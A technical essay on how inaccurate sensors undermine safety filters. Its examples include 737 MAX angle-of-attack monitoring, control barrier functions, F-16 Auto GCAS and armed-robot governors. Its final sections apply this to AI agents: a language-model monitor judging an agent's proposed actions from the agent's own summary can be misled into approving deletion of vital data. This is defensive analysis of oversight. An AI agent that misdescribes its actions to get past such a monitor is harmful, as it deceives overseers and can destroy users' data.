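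The lift calculation does not use a vane, but it depends on airspeed through q. If the pitot probes on the example aircraft read 10% too low, the calculated angle rises from 3° to about 4.2°. If ice makes the indicated speed fall from 250 knots to 60, the calculated angle is about 85°. The computers can easily reject 85° as impossible, but they can't reject 4.2° the same way because it is a plausible angle.

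A trapped pressure in a climbing aircraft is more dangerous because it makes the airspeed read too high. If it reads 10% too high, the calculated angle falls to about 2.1°. An aircraft approaching a stall would then seem further from it than it was, and the calculation would appear to confirm the reading of a vane stuck at a low angle.

An incorrect weight causes smaller errors, but they grow with the angle of attack. Entering a weight 5% too high adds about 0.25° to the calculated angle when the example aircraft flies at 3°, and about 0.6° at 10°.

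The same equation can check airspeed instead. If the vane is working, rearranging it gives a synthetic airspeed:

q = nW / (S(C₀ + C_α·α))

V = √(2q/ρ)

A vane reading of 3° on the example aircraft gives a dynamic pressure of 10,000 pascals and a speed of about 250 knots. On Air France 447, where the vanes worked but the probes iced over, a similar calculation could have provided a rough speed. However, the lift equation can be solved for only one unknown, so if the vanes and probes are both in doubt, it can show that their readings are inconsistent but not which of them is wrong.

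Satellite navigation and inertial instruments can help, but they measure speed over the ground, so the calculation also requires an estimate of the wind. The computers usually get this estimate by comparing ground speed with airspeed. A Kalman filter could therefore attribute a slow drop in measured airspeed, caused by a blocked probe, to a change in the wind. Vitale and colleagues simulated only vane faults, so their results do not show how well the estimator would work with an iced probe.

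A faulty vane can also distort the airspeed, as it did in both MAX accidents. Vitale and colleagues point out that the static pressures on the two sides of Ethiopian 302 were identical until they were corrected for angle of attack. They recommend feeding the uncorrected pressures to the estimator and correcting them with its previous estimate of the angle, because a faulty vane would otherwise distort the estimate meant to check it.

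### Boeing's enhanced angle-of-attack system

Boeing has developed a system for the 737 MAX that checks each vane for signs of failure. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), its software has five monitors based on how a vane should behave at particular stages of flight. The company describes three of them:

- As the aircraft lifts off, each vane should briefly swing to a high angle.
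- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the vane should return to near zero.
- If a bird or another object hits a vane, the reading may jump to a very high value while the vane's heater loses its electric current.

When a vane fails one of these checks, the software either blocks its data or replaces it with a default value, so that the error does not spread to airspeed and altitude. The pilots' main displays show "AOA FAIL" and whether the left or right vane failed. Pilots also have a switch to turn off the stick shaker in case the monitors miss a fault.

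These checks are well suited to the faults in the two MAX accidents. The miscalibrated vane on Lion Air 610 would have read about 20° when it should have read near zero. On Ethiopian 302, the reading jumped at about the time the heater failed. The three checks would be less effective against a vane that worked correctly at take-off and then froze at an ordinary angle in the climb or cruise. The existing comparison between the two vanes could detect one frozen vane once the angle of attack changed, but not two that had frozen together.

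Boeing's test pilots flew the system with simulated failures inserted during flight. No other design discussed here has had in-flight fault tests. The company's engineers also searched several million 737 flight records for vane failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every one. This is good evidence that the system detects the kinds of failure 737s have had. Boeing did not say how often the monitors would have rejected a working vane on the same flights, or whether its engineers had used these failures to design the monitors.

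It is also unclear how far the system relies on a calculated angle. US law calls the system "synthetic", and Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* described it as a third source of angle-of-attack data, but Boeing's explanation covers only vane behaviour and default values. Recognising a failed vane is useful, but it does not replace the lost measurement, as an independent estimate could.

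### From a European request to US law

EASA requested a third source of angle of attack to settle disagreements between the vanes, but the FAA opposed the request, according to Cyprus Mail's *Europe lifts safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet* (2021). Boeing agreed to a software version of this source in September 2020. Patrick Ky, then EASA's executive director, expected it to take 20 to 24 months (Fortune, 2020).

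According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency was concerned because each new generation of the 737 had made more systems dependent on angle of attack, while the design relied heavily on the crew to manage a single vane failure. Simulator trials confirmed that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do. EASA considered the modified aircraft safe to fly with a revised procedure, so it let the MAX return to service before Boeing added the enhancement. Boeing agreed to build it into the 737-10 (MAX 10) and retrofit it to the other models.

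A dispute about cockpit alerts then led to a US law requiring the retrofit. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which set a two-year deadline for certifying new airliners without a modern crew alerting system. According to AVweb's *Congress Smooths MAX 10, 7 Certifications*, the deadline would have blocked the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which had older systems and were still awaiting approval.

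Congress lifted this obstacle in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, the alerting requirement does not apply to aircraft whose manufacturers had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In return, every MAX must eventually have, at Boeing's expense, a "synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system" and a way to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, or equivalent changes that the FAA accepts.

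The deadlines depend on when the FAA certifies the MAX 10. One year after that date, a newly built MAX without the enhancements can no longer get its first airworthiness certificate from the FAA, which it needs to fly in service. Three years after it, nobody may operate a MAX without them. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) confirms both periods and says that the agency will monitor the retrofit of US-registered aircraft.

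The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight control software, crew alerting and engine anti-ice system. That approval did not start either deadline. According to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), the FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, and the required improvements included the enhanced angle-of-attack system.

The production deadline is therefore 20 October 2027 and the retrofit deadline 20 October 2029, which agrees with the months AVweb reported. The retrofit includes hardware as well as software. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* told airlines to expect installation instructions for a new cockpit panel after the MAX 10's approval. Until an airline modifies an older MAX, the plane's crews will not have the message identifying the failed vane.

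## Safety filters whose guarantees assume accurate perception

Engineers fit robots, drones and self-driving cars with safety filters, which do much the same job as flight envelope protection. A safety filter passes, changes or blocks a controller's proposed action based on an estimate of the current state. Many newer filters have a mathematical proof that the machine will stay within its limits. The proof usually assumes that the estimate is correct, so a bad sensor can make the filter activate when it shouldn't or fail to activate when it should, as with flight envelope protection.

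### How a control barrier function works

A control barrier function h(x) gives every state x of a machine a number. The number is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an aircraft with an angle-of-attack limit of 15°, the simplest choice is

h = 15 − α

The filter allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant that sets how quickly the machine may approach its limit. In the aircraft example this becomes

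dα/dt ≤ γ(15 − α)

With γ at 0.5 per second, the angle may rise by up to 5° per second when it is 5°, by 1° per second when it is 13°, and not at all when it is 15°. Above 15° it has to fall. If the condition always holds, then

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−γt)

The right-hand side shrinks but never reaches zero, so an aircraft that starts below 15° stays below 15°.

Of the actions that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's proposal. Far from the limit, this action is usually the proposal itself.

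The proof is about the true angle α, but the computer can only check the estimate α̂. If a vane has frozen at 4°, a filter that does exactly what the proof requires still allows the angle to rise by 5.5° per second, even when the aircraft is already stalling. If a vane reads 24° while the true angle is 3°, the same filter commands the angle to fall by at least 4.5° per second.

Formal models often hide this gap by using one variable for both the real quantity and the measured one. Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021) use separate variables in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their model of a self-driving car has one for the real distance to an obstacle and another for the sensed distance, and a line of code sets the two equal. To represent a compromised sensor, they delete that line and let the sensed value be anything.

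The researchers applied the method to a simple model of MCAS, leaving out the aircraft's dynamics because they are too complicated for current proof methods. They found that with the original design, one bad vane could make a safe aircraft unsafe. They then added a rule that replaces the angle of attack with zero when the two vanes disagree, and proved that one bad vane could no longer do so. This proves only that the fault makes the aircraft no less safe than it was, not that the aircraft is safe. The modelled rule also requires the two readings to be exactly equal, which readings from real vanes never are. Boeing's actual comparison allows a difference of 5.5°, so it misses smaller errors.

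### The margin for a bounded error

If the estimate is never wrong by more than a known amount ε, a filter can allow for the error. The true angle is then at most α̂ + ε, so the computer can enforce

dα/dt ≤ γ(15 − ε − α̂)

Because 15 − ε − α̂ is never more than 15 − α, an action that passes this test also passes the original one, so the proof again holds for the true angle. In effect, the limit on the reading drops from 15° to 15° − ε, or 14° for an error of up to 1°.

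The cost of the margin depends on what the sensor is actually doing:

| Largest error covered | Limit on the reading | Highest true angle if the sensor reads too low by that amount | If it is accurate | If it reads too high by that amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 14° | 15° | 14° | 13° |
| 5° | 10° | 15° | 10° | 5° |
| 21° | −6° | 15° | −6° | −27° |

An airliner flies at an angle of attack of 2 to 3° in cruise and perhaps 7° on approach. It could operate normally under the first row. Under the second, it could not fly a normal approach if the sensor read 5° too high. The third row covers an error as large as the one on Lion Air 610, but the airliner could not fly usefully under it even with a perfect sensor.

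Such a margin protects only against missed activation. It makes false activation more likely because the filter intervenes earlier. The proof still holds during a false activation, since an aircraft diving towards the sea has an angle of attack well below 15°. To rule out such dives, the designer has to add a lower limit. Suppose the filter must also keep the angle above 0°, as a rough stand-in for everything that makes an unnecessary dive dangerous. The reading then has to stay between ε and 15° − ε, a range that shrinks as ε grows and contains only one value when ε reaches 7.5°.

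Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, worked out the margin for a much wider class of machines. They write the rate of change of h as

dh/dt = A(x) + B(x)·u

where u is the control action, A(x) is how fast h would change without it, and B(x) is how strongly the action affects h. An error in x can make all three of A, B and h wrong. Let L_A, L_B and L_h be the most that each can change per unit of error (with a constant γ, which simplifies their version slightly). The filter then requires

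A(x̂) + B(x̂)·u + γh(x̂) ≥ ε(L_A + γL_h + L_B·|u|)

If the filter controls the rate of change of α directly, A is zero, B is −1 and L_h is 1, so the formula gives the 14° limit again.

The last term grows with the size of the action. If the computer is unsure how strongly the controls work in the current state, a large correction carries a large uncertainty of its own. For big enough errors, no action satisfies the requirement. One exists only if

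ε < |B| / L_B or ε < (A + γh) / (L_A + γL_h)

Either the controls must be strong compared with the uncertainty about their effect, or the machine's motion must be safe enough without any correction.

The team tested this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance, by subtracting a constant 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11°) from the measured pitch angle. The ordinary filter let the vehicle leave its safe range, but the filter with the margin kept it inside. In another test, a program trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated position and pitch. Again, only the filter with the margin kept the vehicle in its safe range. However, the largest error in that run was 0.201, just over the 0.2 that the margin assumed, so the proof did not strictly apply to it.

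### Where the error bound comes from

These guarantees depend on knowing ε, the bound on perception error. Engineers can estimate it for a vane from calibration and flight tests, but the estimate doesn't cover a miscalibrated vane. Estimating it is harder for a camera and a neural network. Dean and colleagues point out that machine-learning research mostly studies average error, while a safety guarantee needs a limit on the error in every state the machine might visit. An estimator with a tiny average error can still be badly wrong in a rare situation. They calculate how densely training images must cover each region of the safe set to keep the error there small enough, which requires more examples where the filter has the least room for error.

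*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates a bound while the machine is running, using software that analyses the neural network. Given a limit on how much noise or tampering could have altered the input, the software works out a guaranteed range for the resulting state estimate, and the filter then has to keep the machine safe throughout that range. This is an improvement on guessing ε, but the guarantee still depends on the limit assumed for the input. It covers a small change to the pixels of an image if the designer allowed for it, but may not cover mud on the lens.

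### What recent filters achieve

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares the main ways of handling bounded error in the state estimate. Some filters check the condition at the estimated state and add a margin, as Dean and colleagues' filter does. Others search for an action that is safe in every state within the error bound.

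Checking every possible state is safer in principle, but the calculation is demanding. *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties* (2026) points out that standard methods treat the machine's drift and the effect of its controls as separate unknowns, although both depend on the same state. If an aircraft's speed is uncertain, for example, such a method might combine the weak controls of slow flight with the rapid motion of fast flight. Guarding against this impossible combination restricts the aircraft more than necessary. The paper reformulates the problem to keep the two unknowns linked.

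Rober and colleagues propose a compromise. Their filter takes the worst case for the drift but uses the estimated state for the effect of the controls. They also trained a small neural network to imitate this filter and then tuned it on simulated journeys, so that it adds less margin where the machine has room to spare. In one test, each filter guided a simulated four-rotor drone past an obstacle 1,000 times. These are the results at the higher of the two error levels they list:

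| Filter | Collisions | Ran out of time | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Margin that adapts to the error | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Safe in every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for drift only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Trained network | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The adaptive margin was hardly better than no margin here, although it prevented every collision at small errors in a simpler two-dimensional test. GUARDIAN did badly in that test, with both collisions and timeouts, because the task violated one of its assumptions.

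The trained network has no formal guarantee, although it looks like the best choice in this table. It had zero collisions in 1,000 runs, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per run (at 95% confidence), which is far too high by the standards of aircraft certification. The drift-only filter can sometimes provide a guarantee, because the computer can check whether its chosen action would be safe in every possible state.

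The team also tested the trained network on a Unitree Go2 four-legged robot walking between two obstacles. The robot's own sensors underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the team added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in three out of ten runs with the ordinary filter and in none with the network. If the two filters were equally good, all three collisions would still happen with the ordinary one about one time in ten, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The team had also measured the robot's drift beforehand and set the error bound to cover it, which nobody could do for an aircraft with a newly fitted, miscalibrated vane.

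### Readings that call for opposite actions

A margin works when the true state is somewhere near the estimate. It is much less use when two sensors give very different readings and either could be right. Suppose one vane reads 3° and the other 24°, and the filter has to keep the angle between 0° and 15°, with γ at 0.5 as before. If 24° is correct, the upper limit requires

dα/dt ≤ 0.5 × (15 − 24) = −4.5° per second

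If 3° is correct, the lower limit requires

dα/dt ≥ −0.5 × (3 − 0) = −1.5° per second

The angle cannot fall by both at least 4.5° and at most 1.5° per second, so no action is safe under both readings. In this example, an action can be safe under both only if the readings differ by no more than 15°, the width of the safe range. This agrees with the margin calculation, where an error of 7.5° in either direction reduced the width of the usable range to zero.

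Near obstacles, much smaller errors cause the same problem. If a robot may be slightly left or right of a post, it needs to turn left in the first case and right in the second. This is why, in tests by Rober and colleagues, the filter that guards every possible state sometimes ran out of time without choosing a side.

*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) shows when a computer can determine the true state despite bad sensors. It assumes an attacker can make up to s sensors read anything, which also covers ordinary faults. The true state is certain only if the computer could still determine it after losing any 2s sensors. If all the sensors measure the same quantity, there must be at least 2s + 1 of them. Three vanes can therefore tolerate one bad reading, but tolerating two requires five vanes. Two of the three vanes froze on Lufthansa 1829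 and XL Airways 888T, so from the vanes alone, any of the three readings could have been correct.

Different kinds of sensor can narrow the set of possible states, because a vehicle's position, speed and past commands have to be consistent with each other. The team's method goes through every group of sensors that might be uncompromised and keeps each state that fits that group's recent readings. In their example, a vehicle had eight sensors, two for each of four quantities, and the attacker controlled three. Four possible states remained. The filter found actions that kept all four inside the permitted area, so the vehicle was safe even though the computer could not identify its true state.

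This takes much more computation as the number of sensors grows. With three bad sensors out of eight, there are 56 groups to check, and with ten out of thirty there are about 30 million. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) studies how to find a safe action with less computation.

*Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) addresses the harder problem, in which faults bias the state estimates so much that no action satisfies all the constraints at once. It adds a procedure for finding and resolving these conflicts. Resolving one requires giving up a constraint, and if that constraint came from the working sensor, the guarantee no longer holds.

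### What a filter can do when no action is safe

If the filter acts on one of the readings, it needs evidence about which is more likely to be right, and background rates can supply some. The vane failure rate used earlier for the 737 MAX was 10⁻⁵ per hour. Suppose an airliner comes near a stall equally rarely. If one vane reads 24° and the other 3°, either the first has failed in normal flight (a probability of 10⁻⁵ in any hour), or the aircraft is near a stall and the second has failed (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). The first explanation is 100,000 times as likely. This calculation assumes that stalls and vane failures are independent, which is doubtful in icing, but the assumption would have to be very wrong to change the answer. A calculated angle of attack would be better evidence because it comes from the flight in question.

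The filter can also pass the controller's action through unchanged. This is reasonable if the controller is usually safe without the filter and the fault is short. The redesigned MCAS does this when its angle-of-attack vanes disagree.

A handover to a person works only if that person is paying attention, has enough time, and can see what has failed and what the filter is no longer doing. Air France 447 had two qualified pilots at the controls but met these conditions poorly.

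A fallback is an action that is safe in every state the machine might be in and does not depend on the disputed measurement. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, used one on a real drone. The drone flew circuits inside a square while the team held one of its two position signals constant, added noise to it, scaled it down or shifted it. With an ordinary filter, the drone left the square in every case except added noise. A filter that looked for actions safe at every plausible position brought it back inside each time. If there was no such action, the drone's fallback was to stop and hover.

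The result is good, but the test was easier than real flight. The team made the second position signal by copying the first exactly and then altering it, whereas two real sensors always differ a little. The drone could also hover safely anywhere, which an airliner cannot do. An airliner's closest equivalent is the fixed pitch and thrust of the unreliable-airspeed procedure, but someone has to recognise the fault and start the procedure, though a computer could in principle do both.

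Dean and colleagues also mention that engineers often let the filter violate the safety condition, with a heavy penalty to keep the violation small. The filter then always produces an output, but that output is not necessarily safe.

### Runtime assurance and the F-16

Runtime assurance lets engineers use controllers that are too complex to verify, such as a neural network that flies a drone. A monitor watches the machine's state, and if the machine gets too close to danger, a switch gives control to a much simpler backup that engineers have checked thoroughly. The complex controller can then be wrong without causing an accident. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

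The monitor has to switch while the backup can still save the machine. Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second and its backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 100 / 10 = 10 metres

so the monitor must switch at least 10 metres from the wall. If the speed reading may be 10% too low, the true speed could be 11 metres per second and the stopping distance 12.1 metres. An error of up to a metre in position raises the switching distance to 13.1 metres. The monitor and the backup need correct data just as much as the controller does, and if all three use the same sensor, one fault defeats them together. Checking the backup's code more thoroughly does not help with that.

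The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014, works on a similar principle, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When waiting any longer would make the recovery too late, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

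The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) was designed first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and only third to prevent collisions. This is why it waits until the last moment, later than an alert pilot normally would, and why the pilot can override it. Over Arizona in 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the system pulled the F-16 out of the resulting dive. By the early 2020s, its developers credited it with saving at least ten pilots.

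Each of these Auto GCAS saves is fairly convincing, because an unconscious pilot a few seconds from the ground has little other chance of survival. They are weaker evidence of how the system behaves with bad data. It relies on the aircraft's position, its altitude and the map, and a large error in any of them could cause a needless pull-up or a missed one. A needless pull-up is usually less dangerous than a needless dive because it takes the aircraft away from the ground, which probably accounts for much of the system's advantage over MCAS. A false activation of Auto GCAS briefly pulls the aircraft up, and the pilot can override it, while the original MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

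### Armed robots, learning agents and AI assistants

In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. It sits between the robot's controller and its weapon and blocks any use of force that isn't permitted by rules drawn from the laws of war and the mission's orders.

The governor has the same weakness as a barrier function. Its rule against firing at civilians applies only to people whom the robot's perception system has labelled as civilians. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 people in an area are combatants, and that the system recognises 95% of combatants and mislabels 1% of civilians as combatants. It will label about 9.5 combatants correctly and about 9.9 civilians wrongly, so more than half of the people it labels as combatants will be civilians. The governor could approve firing at those civilians without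 breaking any of its rules. Arkin's design has an advantage over an aircraft because it can nearly always fall back on holding fire, although doing so can put the robot's own side at risk.

Shields do a similar job in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. A shield uses a model of the environment to block any action that could lead to an unsafe state. When the program can observe only part of its surroundings, the shield has to track every state the program might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. If there is a pit to a robot's left or right and the robot hasn't detected which, the shield blocks moves in both directions until it has. As with conflicting vanes, there may be no permitted action. The guarantee also fails if the true state is not among those the shield tracks, for example because the designer assumed that a sensor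 never freezes.

AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer raise the problem in a less mathematical form. A filter, often another language model, may use a description of the situation to judge a proposed action, such as deleting a folder. That description is the filter's state estimate. If the folder holds a company's only customer records but is described as holding test data, a reasonable filter will approve the deletion. The opposite error would block harmless work.

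These comparisons are inferred from the aviation cases and have not been tested. A filter that relies on the agent's own summary is like MCAS relying on one angle-of-attack vane. A second language model reading the same summary adds no independent source of information, and both models can be misled together, much as several vanes can fail in the same rain. It would help more to get the facts separately, for example by checking directly which programs use the folder. The numerical margin has no obvious counterpart, because mistaking customer records for test data is not a small numerical error. The method of guarding against several possible situations can still be applied. If the filter cannot determine which kind of folder it is, moving the folder somewhere recoverable is safe in either case, but deleting it is safe only if it contains test data.

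### Where the analogy with aircraft is weak

A computer can check a vane's reading against a calculated angle of attack because the physics of aircraft is well understood. No equation relates the description of an office computer network to its actual condition. Robots fall between these cases because they move predictably among unpredictable people.

Aviation also has failure rates based on millions of flight hours with nearly identical parts. These rates are uncertain, especially for failures with a common cause, but engineers can use them to judge one explanation for a sensor disagreement 100,000 times more likely than another. A perception network's error rate depends on its input, and a software update can suddenly change it. Ice may freeze two vanes at similar angles by chance, but such rates are even less useful when an attacker is tampering with a system's inputs, because the attacker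 would deliberately choose the most damaging combination.

Airliners have redundant sensors, but many robots have only one camera for a given view, and many AI agents have only one account of their task. Designers can add more sources, but it is harder to judge whether they are independent when they are neural networks trained on much the same data.

Airline pilots train for failures, and two of them fly each aircraft. A person supervising AI agents may approve hundreds of actions a day with no practice in spotting false descriptions. If trained crews struggled to diagnose a faulty vane within a few minutes, it would be optimistic to expect that person to do better.

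In other respects, software agents have an easier problem than aircraft. An aircraft has to keep flying while the crew works out what is wrong, but a software agent can often wait while someone checks, and many of its actions are reversible. Its safety filter can therefore block an action whenever the filter has conflicting information, though this causes some delay. The filter can't do this for urgent or permanent actions, where an accurate state estimate matters most.
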